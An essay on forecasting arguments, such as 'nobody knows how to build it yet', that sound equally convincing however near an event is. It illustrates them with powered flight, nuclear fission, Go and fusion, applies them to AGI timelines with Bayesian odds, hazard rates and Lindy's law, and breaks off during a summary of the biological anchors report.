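# Forecasting arguments that sound equally convincing however near the event is

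## What it means for an argument not to change with distance

A timeline argument is a reason for thinking that an event, such as the arrival of a technology, will come soon or late. Some timeline arguments would sound about as good fifty years before the event as one year before it, so they are a poor guide to whether the event is fifty years away or one. A common example is "Nobody knows how to build it yet", which was true of the aeroplane about fifty years before the first powered flight and still true two years before.

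In the 1840s two English inventors, William Henson and John Stringfellow, spent three years trying to fly a one-seventh scale model of Henson's planned steam aeroplane. According to the Linda Hall Library's history of the machine, the model travelled well down a suspended wire but lacked the power to stay up without it, and Henson gave up. Stringfellow flew a new model inside an empty warehouse in 1848. For another 55 years, nobody could build a powered machine that would carry a person in free flight.

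By September 1901 things had improved, but the sentence was still true. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, Wilbur Wright (1901) said the difficulties lay in wings, power, and balancing and steering. He thought engineers had largely solved the first two, but nobody had solved balancing and steering. That summer's trials had also gone badly. The brothers' new glider lifted far less than the published tables of air pressure implied, and they could explain this only by supposing the tables were wrong. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Orville and Wilbur Wright remembered 1901 as the year they realised that everyone in the field was "simply groping in the dark". Wilbur told his brother that year that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew on 17 December 1903, 27 months after the lecture.

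Other facts had changed a good deal between Henson's day and Wright's. Octave Chanute, the engineer who introduced Wright's lecture, told the audience that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901, steam engines weighed as little as 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines 12½ to 15. Anyone tracking engine weights could see the difference between 1886 and 1901, even though the answer to whether anybody knew how to build an aeroplane was still "no".

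### The terms

A distance-insensitive argument is a timeline argument that would be just as available and convincing when the event is near as when it is far off. Distance here means the time left before the event. Nobody knows this distance until the event has happened, so it is easy to miss that an argument that seems to be about the present could have been made at almost any other time.

An argument's insensitivity to distance is a matter of degree. After the gliding trials of 1902, the Wrights had measurements they trusted and a system of balance that worked in wind, and they thought they were ready to build a powered machine. "Nobody knows how" was becoming false, but hardly anyone besides the two of them could have noticed. To the rest of the world, the argument stayed as convincing as ever until the machine flew, and to many people for some time afterward.

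Saying how far an argument should move a forecast takes a few terms from probability. The prior is the probability someone holds before considering the argument or evidence in question. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if the event is near with how probable it is if the event is far:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{event near})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{event far})}$$

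A forecaster turns the prior into odds and multiplies them by the ratio. To use invented figures, suppose someone in 1901 gives powered flight within five years a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. If flight is far off, it is practically certain that nobody yet knows how to build an aeroplane. If flight is near, somebody may already know, so say there is a 90% chance that nobody does. The ratio is then 0.9, and the forecast drops from 10% to about 9%. Now suppose that engines as light as Chanute's had a 60% chance of existing if flight was near and a 20% chance if it was far. That ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the forecast rises from 10% to 25%. An observation with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, however true or interesting it is.

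The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For flight, it might be the chance that somebody flies in 1902 if nobody has by the end of 1901. A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. An example is the share of earlier full-sized powered flying machines that worked, which was zero in 1901.

Many present-day arguments of this type concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions differ. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses the term for a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance", which leaves open how many kinds of work the machine must do and how well.

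### Four templates

Three arguments for a late date turn up so often, and in such similar words, that it is easiest to write them with a blank for the technology:

- Unknown unknowns: "Building ____ will run into obstacles that nobody has thought of, so it is further away than it looks."
- Missing breakthrough: "____ needs a fundamental idea that nobody has had yet, so it is a long way off."
- Past hype: "People said ____ was close before, and nothing came of it, so it is not close now."

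One more template leads to the opposite conclusion:

- Current pace: "At this rate, ____ is only a few years off."

In 1901, each of the arguments for a late date had good evidence behind it when applied to powered flight. There were many unknown obstacles. In that summer's glides the Wrights found that the centre of pressure on a curved wing moved the opposite way from what they had read, and that the glider sometimes turned in the opposite direction to the one they expected. The fixed tail fin they added as a remedy made the machine dangerous. Such surprises did not become rarer as the first flight approached. Wilbur had said in his lecture that people already knew how to build propellers, but when the brothers designed their own, they learned that marine engineers had only rules of thumb after a century of use, and they needed months to work out a theory. Even in 1904, when they were already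 flying a powered machine, they discovered that it would sometimes roll over in a turn whatever the pilot did. So "there are obstacles we don't know about" was true of flying both before the first flight and the year after it.

The missing breakthrough in 1901 was control, and Wright said that once somebody worked that out, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". This claim is more specific and more useful than the template, because it names the missing thing and somebody could check later whether it was still missing. The AI versions vary a lot in how easy they are to check. Armstrong and Sotala cite the physicist David Deutsch for the view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. It is hard to say what evidence would show, in any given year, that this understanding had got closer.

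The argument from past hype was even stronger. Between 1885 and 1900 there was more activity in aeronautics than ever before, and for a while there was real hope. Then Hiram Maxim stopped after spending $100,000, a machine that Clément Ader built with French government money failed, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher died in glider accidents. According to the Wrights, the public came to class believers in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion. The brothers invited everyone living within five or six miles to watch their first powered flight, but only five people came. The others did not care to stand in a cold December wind to watch, "as they no doubt thought, another flying machine not fly". That was a sensible inference from the earlier failures, but it would have been just as sensible on any earlier day.

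Enthusiasts in the 1890s could have used the "current pace" template about flight, and would have been roughly a decade early. In AI, the roboticist Hans Moravec projected in 1988 that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, and that strong AI would arrive around then. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with a series of AI forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware. Computers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argues that the date also depended on how much people knew about building minds and how much computing power a given level of knowledge would require, and Moravec had no way to graph either. A smooth trend in one input can continue for decades while the projected arrival always remains well in the future.

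### True, relevant, and informative about distance

Debates about these arguments tend to go badly because people mix up three questions: whether the argument is true, whether it supports a low probability in general, and whether it gives any reason to think the event is far away *now*.

The argument "nobody knows how to build it yet" was true in 1901. It was also relevant in general, since people seldom build a thing in the same year that nobody knows how to build it, so the hazard rate in a typical year was low. Someone who bet every New Year from 1849 onward that no one would make a powered flight in the next twelve months would have won 54 bets in a row and lost the 55th. The argument was a good reason to take the bet each time, but it didn't help to identify the year to refuse, because it looked the same in 1849 as in 1902, and very nearly the same in 1903.

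The usual mistake is to respond to the question of whether an argument changes with distance by giving evidence that the argument is true. One person points out that an argument would have sounded equally good at any date, and the other replies that researchers really do lack the crucial idea, which nobody had denied. Another mistake is to count the same general evidence twice. If a forecaster has already settled on a low hazard rate because new technologies are hard and most attempts fail, hearing someone repeat those reasons adds no new evidence, because the prior already includes them.

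An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the forecast where it was, which may well be "probably decades". People who have just noticed that an argument is distance-insensitive make the reverse mistake of treating the discovery as a sign that the event is near. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky is careful to have his character say that strong AI could still arrive in 2010 for all he knows, even though he calls Moravec's reasoning for that date completely broken.

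An elaborate forecast, like a one-line argument, can rest on sound premises and still give the wrong date. Yudkowsky's dialogue was aimed mainly at a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing power needed for AGI by comparison with biology and put the median date around 2050. A later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that most of the assumptions her contemporaries had challenged held up, but that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Moravec also had a sound premise, but his date was too early, while Cotra's, if the review is right, was too late.

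Some objections to a timeline argument challenge its general relevance, which is different from objecting that it doesn't change with distance. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo disputes the claim that AI must be hard to build because the brain is so complex and mysterious. He argues that evolution tends to produce complex and mysterious things even where a simple design would do almost as well, so the mystery is "almost zero evidence" of difficulty. If he is right, the argument should not even lower the prior. Saying only that the brain looked equally mysterious in 1960 is a weaker objection, because the mystery might still be a good reason to expect AI to take a long time, even if it doesn't help us judge how much time is left.

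The idea comes from several sources, mostly writing about AI. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that the most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. The predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that any sign of approaching AGI would stay open to dispute until the end. In the 2021 dialogue, he argued that a thirty-year estimate published two years before AGI would be "exactly as informative then as it is now". In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander extended the point to rules of thumb that are almost always right and for that reason give no warning of the exceptions.

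Someone can weigh a timeline argument in five steps. The first is to calculate what the argument implies about timing, and so how far it could move a forecast. The second is to backdate it, by asking what the same argument would have implied at earlier dates, or about inventions with known arrival dates. Each type of argument then needs its own test, because a claim about a missing breakthrough, unknown obstacles, past hype or the current pace can come with extra facts that do vary with distance from the event. The fourth step is to look for indicators, which are observations named in advance that are more likely close to the event than far from it. The last is to check whether the forecaster's dates have moved over the years as they should.

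## Work out what the argument says about timing

Some timeline arguments could move a forecast by only a point or two even if everybody accepted them, and a minute of arithmetic is enough to find out. Multiplying prior odds by the likelihood ratio is Bayes' rule in its odds form, which in full is:

$$\frac{P(\text{near} \mid \text{argument})}{P(\text{far} \mid \text{argument})} = \frac{P(\text{near})}{P(\text{far})} \times \frac{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{near})}{P(\text{argument} \mid \text{far})}$$

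"Argument" in this formula means hearing the argument from informed people and having no good answer to it.

Suppose a forecaster gives some technology a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Then she hears that nobody knows how to build it. She thinks she would hear this with probability 0.95 if the technology were more than five years away, and with probability 0.90 if it were closer, since most people don't know what the leading group knows. Multiplying her odds by 0.90/0.95 lowers them from 0.25 to about 0.237, and her forecast falls from 20% to about 19%.

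Suppose instead she hears that no version of the technology has worked in a laboratory, even for a few seconds. She would again expect to hear this with probability 0.95 if the technology were far off. If it were near, some laboratory would probably have a crude version running, so she puts the probability of hearing this at 0.30. The ratio of 0.30 to 0.95 is 0.32, so the odds fall to 0.079 and the forecast drops to 7%.

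Both arguments were almost certain to turn up if the technology was far away, so they differ only in how often she would hear them if it were near. That probability alone limits how far an argument can lower her forecast. If she would hear an argument 90% of the time in the last five years, its ratio is at least 0.9, because the probability in the denominator cannot exceed 1. Such an argument cannot take a forecast of 20% below 18%. To get from 20% to 5%, she would need an argument that turns up at most about one time in five when the event is near. Few people who say "nobody knows how to build it" have asked whether they would hear it that rarely in the last five years.

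With the same figures, *not* hearing the argument would be much better evidence than hearing it. The chance that informed people have stopped saying that nobody knows how to build the technology is 10% if it is near and 5% if it is far. That ratio of 2 would raise the forecast from 20% to 33%.

A forecaster should update again when another person makes the same argument only if that person looked into the matter separately and could have come to a different view. If ten people make the argument and she multiplies her odds by 0.95 for each of them, she ends up at about 13%. If nine of them got the argument from the tenth, she should multiply only once, which leaves her at 19%.

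### A forecast that never changes can be correct

A good reply is that an argument for "20 more years" may sound equally good every year because "20 more years" is the right forecast every year.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated this with a die in a comment under Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. She makes one roll and then has a 95% chance of being back where she started, so the expected number of rolls is $E = 1 + 0.95E$, which gives $E = 20$. The same is true after ten rolls without a 1, or after a hundred. Just before the 1 appears, she will still expect 20 more rolls, and she will be wrong by 19. Garrabrant wrote that he can predict this error "but I can't do anything about it", and that there is nothing wrong with this.

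He is right, so a forecast date that keeps receding does not by itself prove that the forecaster reasons badly. With the die, the expected date should get one roll later with each roll. Another commenter on the essay mentioned the same pattern, "AGI getting one day later in expectation each day", as something recent evidence ought to prevent.

What the die does not license is relaxing. Even though the expected wait is 20 rolls, the chance of a 1 within the next five is

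$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

By the fourteenth roll, a 1 is more likely than not to have come up. The most likely roll for the first 1 is the next one, at 5%, because each later roll happens only if all the earlier ones failed. Someone who hears "20 rolls" and plans to start preparing at the fifteenth will be too late about half the time. The average is as high as 20 because a few runs are very long, with about one in twenty going past 60 rolls.

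The calculation with odds also holds for the die. "No 1 has come up yet" is true before every roll until the 1 appears, whether that is two rolls away or forty, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The roller's 5% comes from knowing the die, not from the fact that no 1 has appeared, so she has no reason to lower it each time somebody points that fact out.

One reader of Garrabrant's comment objected that people can study AI, while nobody learns anything from staring at a die. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it matters for the analogy. The die is the right model for a forecaster who can see nothing that changes as the event approaches. In the case of flight, forecasters could see that engines were getting lighter. Anyone who kept the same forecast was in effect claiming that engine weight made no difference, or that some piece of bad news had cancelled it out. Either claim might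 have been defensible, but the die analogy doesn't support it.

### Converting "fifty years away" into a yearly chance

Unlike a die, which has a known hazard rate, timeline arguments usually come with a phrase like "decades away" or no number at all. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who thought AI was further off than he did, admitted that most of her intuitions had no timelines attached and that the numbers she gave under pressure contradicted each other. Turning the phrase into a hazard rate helps because the rate implies how likely the event is in the next few years.

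Take "fifty years away" as a median, meaning that the event is as likely to come before fifty years as after. If the hazard rate $h$ is constant, the chance of getting through fifty years without the event is one half, so $(1-h)^{50} = 1/2$. For a median of $N$ years,

$$h = 1 - 2^{-1/N}, \qquad P(\text{within } r \text{ years}) = 1 - 2^{-r/N}.$$

With $N = 50$ the hazard rate is about 1.4% a year, and the chance within five years is about 7%.

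| "This many years away" (median) | Chance per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 29% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 16% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3% |

If the speaker meant "fifty years" as an average, as with the die's 20 rolls, the hazard rate is 2% a year and the five-year chance is about 10%. If they meant "*at least* fifty years", they are putting the five-year chance at practically zero. That far stronger claim needs evidence that would hardly ever appear in the five years before such an event. People switch between these readings without noticing, so it helps to ask which one they mean.

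The conversion also reveals contradictions. At a constant hazard rate, the worked example's prior of a 20% chance within five years implies a median of about fifteen and a half years. Somebody who accepts that prior and also says the event is "fifty years away" is making two inconsistent forecasts.

When Wilbur Wright said "fifty years" in 1901, he presumably meant something stronger than a median estimate. Even if we generously treat it as a median, the remark implied only about a 3% chance of the flight the brothers made 27 months later. Over the whole run of 55 New Year bets, however, a constant low hazard rate would have been a respectable forecast. A forecaster who had somehow settled on 1 in 55 at the start would have put the median at about 38 years. Her yearly probability would have been about right on average, but she would have had no idea how close flight was, and would have repeated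 "about 38 years" every January, including January 1903.

"Nobody knows how to build it" can be one reason to choose 1.4% a year over 5%. But a forecaster who has already counted it should stay at 1.4% when she hears it again next year.

### When the length of the wait counts as evidence

The roller knows that her die has twenty sides. Nobody knows the equivalent number for an uninvented technology, so a long wait is evidence about that number. If a die with an unknown number of sides has gone two hundred rolls without a 1, it probably has many sides.

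Cook (2012), in *The Lindy Effect*, compared three patterns of survival. People have a rising hazard rate, so the older someone is, the fewer years they can expect to live. Atoms have a constant hazard rate. Technologies in use have a hazard rate inversely proportional to their age, so if all anyone knows about a technology is how long it has been around, a fair estimate is that it will last about that long again. This estimate is called Lindy's law. According to Ord (2023), in a paper also titled *The Lindy Effect*, the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the law in 1982 after an anecdote about predicting how long comedians' careers would last. To forecast when something will be invented, the law is applied to how long it has remained uninvented.

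The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached much the same rule from a different assumption, that an observer with no reason to think otherwise is probably not observing at a special time. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he used the rule to put limits on how long the human species would survive.

Let $T$ be the whole length of the wait and $t$ the part that has already elapsed. If the moment of asking falls at random within the wait, the fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than $r$ exactly when $T$ is greater than $t + r$, which is the same as saying that $t/T$ is less than $t/(t+r)$. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 falls below any given value $x$ with probability $x$. Therefore

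$$P(\text{remaining wait} > r) = \frac{t}{t+r}.$$

Setting this equal to one half gives $r = t$, so the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed. Setting it to three quarters gives the 25th percentile, $r = t/3$, and setting it to one quarter gives the 75th, $r = 3t$. Gott first tried this on the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same formula to the nine years since the last large change of method in AI, which gives a one-in-four chance of another within three years.

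Ord derives the formula without any random moment of asking. Suppose the hazard rate is some constant $k$, as with a die, but the forecaster knows only that it lies between 0 and a maximum $K$ and thinks every value in that range equally likely. With a known $k$, the chance of the wait lasting beyond time $t$ would be $e^{-kt}$. Averaging over the possible values of $k$ gives

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt},$$

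where the approximation holds once $Kt$ is large. The chance of waiting another $r$ years after $t$ years have gone by is $S(t+r)/S(t)$, which is again $t/(t+r)$. Laplace's rule, which gives the chance that a run of failures will end on the next trial, is the version for separate trials.

In Ord's derivation, the true hazard rate stays constant, but the forecaster's estimate of it falls to about $1/t$ a year after $t$ years without the event, because each such year is stronger evidence against high rates than against low ones. A long wait can therefore justify a later forecast even when the event's yearly chance hasn't fallen.

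Ord extends this to a case that fits technology better, in which the hazard rate rises each year, as it might with more researchers and better tools. If the rate rises in proportion to time but nobody knows how steeply, the same averaging gives $(t/(t+r))^2$ instead of $t/(t+r)$. After fifty years of waiting, the median is then about 21 more years rather than 50, and the chance within five years is 17% rather than 9%. After sixty years, the median is about 25 more years. So a forecaster who is sure that the field is getting closer can still rationally push the median back when nothing arrives.

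The physicist Carlton Caves attacked Gott's version of the formula in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000). In one of his examples, a woman is celebrating her fiftieth birthday, and the formula gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another, a prisoner wakes up next to a timer that releases poison gas after 30 minutes and has been ticking for 20. The formula gives a two-thirds chance that ten minutes or more remain, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain. For an atom that has an average life of 20 minutes and is already 15 minutes old, the formula gives a 20% chance of lasting another hour. The correct figure is 5%, whatever the atom's age.

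Caves argues that the mistake is to draw a prediction from "my visit is random." Someone who knows when the wait began should start with the probabilities they gave to each possible duration beforehand, rule out the durations already exceeded, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The result depends on those initial probabilities, and the randomness of the visit doesn't affect it.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reported that about 94.6% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared had left office within the formula's 95% range. This result is less impressive given how wide the range is. It runs from one thirty-ninth of the elapsed time to 39 times it, so after fifty years of waiting, the remaining time could be anywhere from 15 months to 1,950 years. Ord shows that, over all the moments at which someone could ask, estimating the remaining time as equal to the elapsed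 time is too high in half of cases and too low in the other half, even for human lifespans, where it is a terrible estimate. Good average calibration is therefore weak evidence that the formula suits any particular case.

I think the two derivations make the formula reasonable, except that it needs a starting date, which is harder to choose for an invention than for a play or a presidency. Someone applying the formula to powered flight in 1901 could defensibly start from Stringfellow's model of 1848 or from the burst of activity that began in 1885, and that choice matters more than the formula does. Starting from 1848 gives a median wait of 53 more years and a 9% chance of flight within five. Starting from 1885 gives a median of 16 years and a 24% chance within five.

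### When a search can run out of places

Sometimes each failure makes success on the next try more likely. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave their subjects a problem about a missing letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty. How does each empty drawer change the chance that the letter is in the desk, and the chance that it is in the next drawer?

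Each drawer starts with a 10% chance and "somewhere else" has 20%. The problem is therefore the same as one with ten equally likely drawers, two of them locked. After $i$ empty drawers, $10 - i$ places remain, of which $8 - i$ are in the desk:

$$P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{8-i}{10-i}, \qquad P(\text{in the next drawer}) = \frac{1}{10-i}.$$

| Empty drawers so far | Letter in the desk | Letter in the next drawer |
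|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the chance that the search will ever succeed falls and the chance that it succeeds on the next try rises. Both are one third when one drawer is left, because that drawer is the only place in the desk still to be searched.

Falk and her colleagues give a version about waiting instead of searching. A geneticist thought his dean might call between ten and eleven. As the morning went on, he was right to think a call less and less likely, and also right to grow more nervous about putting the next bottle of flies to sleep, since a call while he was inspecting them would let them wake up and escape.

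Arguments about technology often confuse these two chances. "They have tried six approaches and none worked" may be a fair reason to doubt that the list contains the answer. The same failures can still raise the chance that the next approach works, but only if the list is finite, each failure eliminates an entry, and the entries were about equally promising to begin with. Researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, which can keep that chance nearly constant for most of a finite search, as it is with rolls of a die. Suppose the eight drawers had started with chances of 20, 16, 13, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 3%, again totaling 80%. The chance for the next drawer would then have stayed at about 20% through the fifth drawer and fallen to 13% by the eighth.

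A forecast that spreads its probability evenly over a period has the same structure as the desk, even if the forecaster doesn't think of it as a search. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter said they had held a nearly uniform distribution for AGI over the next century, with 5% left for all later times. This is equivalent to a desk with a hundred drawers and a 95% prior. The hazard rate starts just under 1% a year and would reach about 6.6% after ninety years without AGI. By then, the chance of AGI arriving within the century would have fallen from 95% to 66%.

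The hazard rate can also rise because the event needs several steps, one after another. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* suggests starting a model of AGI's arrival from a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the total time for a number of steps that each have the same constant hazard rate. Suppose the die roller needs three 1s instead of one. At the start, her chance of finishing within five rolls is about 0.1%. Once she has two of the three, it is 23%. If somebody else is rolling and she learns only whether the game is over, her estimate of the chance that the next roll ends it starts at zero, reaches about 2.7% after 60 rolls, and rises slowly toward 5%. Someone who can see which steps are complete therefore knows something about how far off the event is, while someone who knows only that the last step is missing does not.

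### Telling which shape an argument assumes

The test is to ask the person making the argument what they would say if many more years passed without the event. If they would say "the same as now", they are assuming a constant hazard rate. If they would say "then it must be even harder than I thought", they are reasoning by Lindy's law. If they would say "then it must be nearly here", they are assuming a search through a limited number of possibilities, or a series of steps that people are completing.

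Any of these assumptions can lead to the same stated forecast today. The table follows three forecasts of roughly "fifty years away" through forty years without the event. The Lindy forecast assumes that fifty years have already passed, and the finite search forecast is the commenter's, which spreads the probability evenly over a century.

| Assumed shape | Median wait today | Chance within five years today | Median wait after 40 quiet years | Chance within five years then |
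|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 50 years | 7% | 50 years | 7% |
| Lindy's law | 50 years | 9% | 90 years | 5% |
| Finite search | 53 years | 5% | 33 years | 8% |

In this case, the choice of shape hardly affects a decision about the next five years, and it would be more useful to check whether "fifty" is right. The shape matters a good deal to anyone who plans to keep the forecast and use it again later.

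Each assumption also requires specific information from the person making it. Someone who assumes a constant rate needs a number for it, and a reason for that number besides the fact that the event hasn't happened. Someone who uses Lindy's law needs a date when the wait began. Someone who assumes a rising rate needs a list of the places still to search or the steps still to complete, and a way to tell when each is finished. If the person can supply none of these, the argument contains no information about timing yet, and the forecast should stay at the prior.

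## Rerun the argument at earlier dates and on other inventions

Even when an argument comes with no number, anyone can check it against the past. The backdating test does this in four steps:

1. Replace the technology's name with a blank, and write down which event counts as arrival.
2. Pick the dates before looking anything up, for instance every tenth year since people began trying, plus five years, two years and one year before the event.
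3. For each date, ask whether the argument was true and whether a well-informed person would have found it convincing, using only what people knew at the time.
4. Set the answers beside the number of years that actually remained.

If the answers are the same fifty years before the event as two years before it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If the argument became true only at some later point, the time from then until the event is the warning it would have given.

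The third step is the easiest to get wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky points out that someone looking back can search a thousand trends for one that led to the right date, even if nobody had singled it out beforehand. Falling engine weight seems like an obvious way to predict powered flight in 1903 only to people who already know how light the engine had to be.

### Four famous forecasts

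Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" comes from a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, in which he recalled a remark from seven years earlier. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, has "a thousand years" instead. Wilbur based the remark on a summer of bad trials, a reason every experimenter since Henson could have given. That reason stopped applying to the Wrights, but not to anyone else, about fourteen months before they flew.

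Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". According to *The Times*, his reason was that the process was a very inefficient way of producing energy. Experimenters had to fire huge numbers of particles for each nucleus they hit, so they spent far more energy than they released. This was still true in the autumn of 1938. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. By the following spring, several laboratories had detected extra neutrons released by the splitting, so one hit might cause the next. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Someone who had regularly checked whether Rutherford's reason still held,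 instead of remembering only his conclusion, would have had more than three and a half years' warning.

Early in 1939, Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance of working, if the physicist Leo Szilard remembered correctly. Szilard recalled in his *Reminiscences*, published in 1968 after his death, that he and Isidor Rabi had asked Fermi about the danger of a chain reaction. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released neutrons and that somebody could make a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. The popular story that Fermi was 90% sure a chain reaction was impossible goes back to this account. Fermi gave his estimate before anybody had done the deciding experiment, and a 10% forecast isn't bad just because the event happened. His doubt is also a poor example of an argument that never changes, because nobody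 could have stated it before December 1938 and experiments had largely removed it within a few months.

Forecasts about the board game Go are a better example. In July 1997, soon after a computer beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that Go might take a hundred years or longer. In May 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* maybe ten years, but said he disliked making predictions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and the far stronger Lee Sedol five months later. "No program can beat a professional on even terms" was true every day until the first of those matches. The number of free stones a program needed to beat a professional was a better guide for people who followed the field. It fell from nine in 2008 to four in 2012, but it was still four in 2014, so Coulom's estimate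 was reasonable given the evidence he had.

### The doubts that turned out to be right

All of these forecasts concern things that later came about, and people repeat them because they were embarrassing. They therefore give a distorted picture of informed opinion near the event. Szilard thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons soon after reading a newspaper account of Rutherford's speech, and he applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. A poll of nuclear physicists that year would have included his view, which a collection of bad predictions omits.

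The collection also omits every case where the same argument was right. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that people would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. A sceptic could have answered that nobody had got more energy out of a controlled fusion reaction than they had put in. That answer was true in 1955, 1975, 1995 and 2015, and each time commercial fusion power was more than ten years away. It became false, in a narrow sense, in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel capsule by aiming 2.05 megajoules of laser light at it. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station yet sells electricity from fusion.

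Counting dates instead of quotations is one way to get a fairer sample. For each technology, the table shows the number of New Year's Days on which a standard doubt about it was true, as far as the public could tell. The count for Go starts after the first working program, in 1968, and the count for fusion stops at the last year whose five-year outcome is known.

| Event | Doubt | New Year's Days when the doubt was true | Of these, event less than five years away |
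|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Nobody knows how to build an aeroplane | 55 (1849–1903) | 5 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Known reactions cost more energy than they return | 6 (1934–1939) | 2 |
| Program beats a Go professional | No program can do it on even terms | 47 (1969–2015) | 5 |
| Commercial fusion power | Nobody has got out more energy than they put in | 66 (1956–2021) | 0 |

Three of the five people quoted above, Wright, Fermi and Coulom, spoke less than five years before the event. Their quotes alone would suggest that when an expert doubts something will happen, it is probably less than five years away. But the event was that close on only 12 of the 174 New Year's Days, or 7%.

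The same counts give a likelihood ratio. The last five years before each of the three events that happened include fifteen New Year's Days in total, and the doubt was still true on twelve of them, or 80%. It was true on every more distant day. The ratio is therefore 0.8, which would lower a forecast of 20% to about 17%. Leaving fusion out of the table wouldn't change this ratio, because fusion adds only distant days, and the doubt was true on every distant day for the other events too. It would raise the base rate from 7% to 11%. The fusion example is therefore a good reason to start with a lower prior, but it doesn't make the doubt stronger evidence that an event is distant.

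The 0.8 rests on only three arrivals, far too few to make it reliable, and the 7% depends heavily on which failures are included. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the work in 1961. Adding that case lowers the 7% to about 5%, and a sceptic could lower it further by adding more failures. Forecasters can avoid this if they choose cases by a rule that ignores how they ended, such as taking every technology on a 1950 list of expected inventions and following each one to the present.

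Some arguments even sound more convincing as the event approaches. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala took the age of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers published in 1859, as a hint that mathematicians were probably not about to solve it. A hint of this kind gets slightly stronger with every year that passes without a proof, so it is strongest just before someone finds one.

### The biological anchors report

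Elaborate forecasts need rerunning at earlier dates as much as one-line arguments do. In a 169-page report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 when somebody would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander (2022) went through the report's method step by step in *Biological Anchors*.

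Cotra began with the brain, which has about $10^{15}$ synapses. If each fires about once a second and each firing counts as one arithmetical operation, the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. She assumed that an AI would be ten times less efficient and need $10^{16}$. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. She had no single good estimate of the training computation, so she used six and weighted them.

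| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes while growing up | $10^{24}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, learning from tasks that take minutes | $10^{30}$ | 20% |
| The same, with tasks that take hours | $10^{33}$ | 30% |
| The same, with tasks that take years | $10^{36}$ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome implies | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
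| What all animals' nervous systems computed during evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

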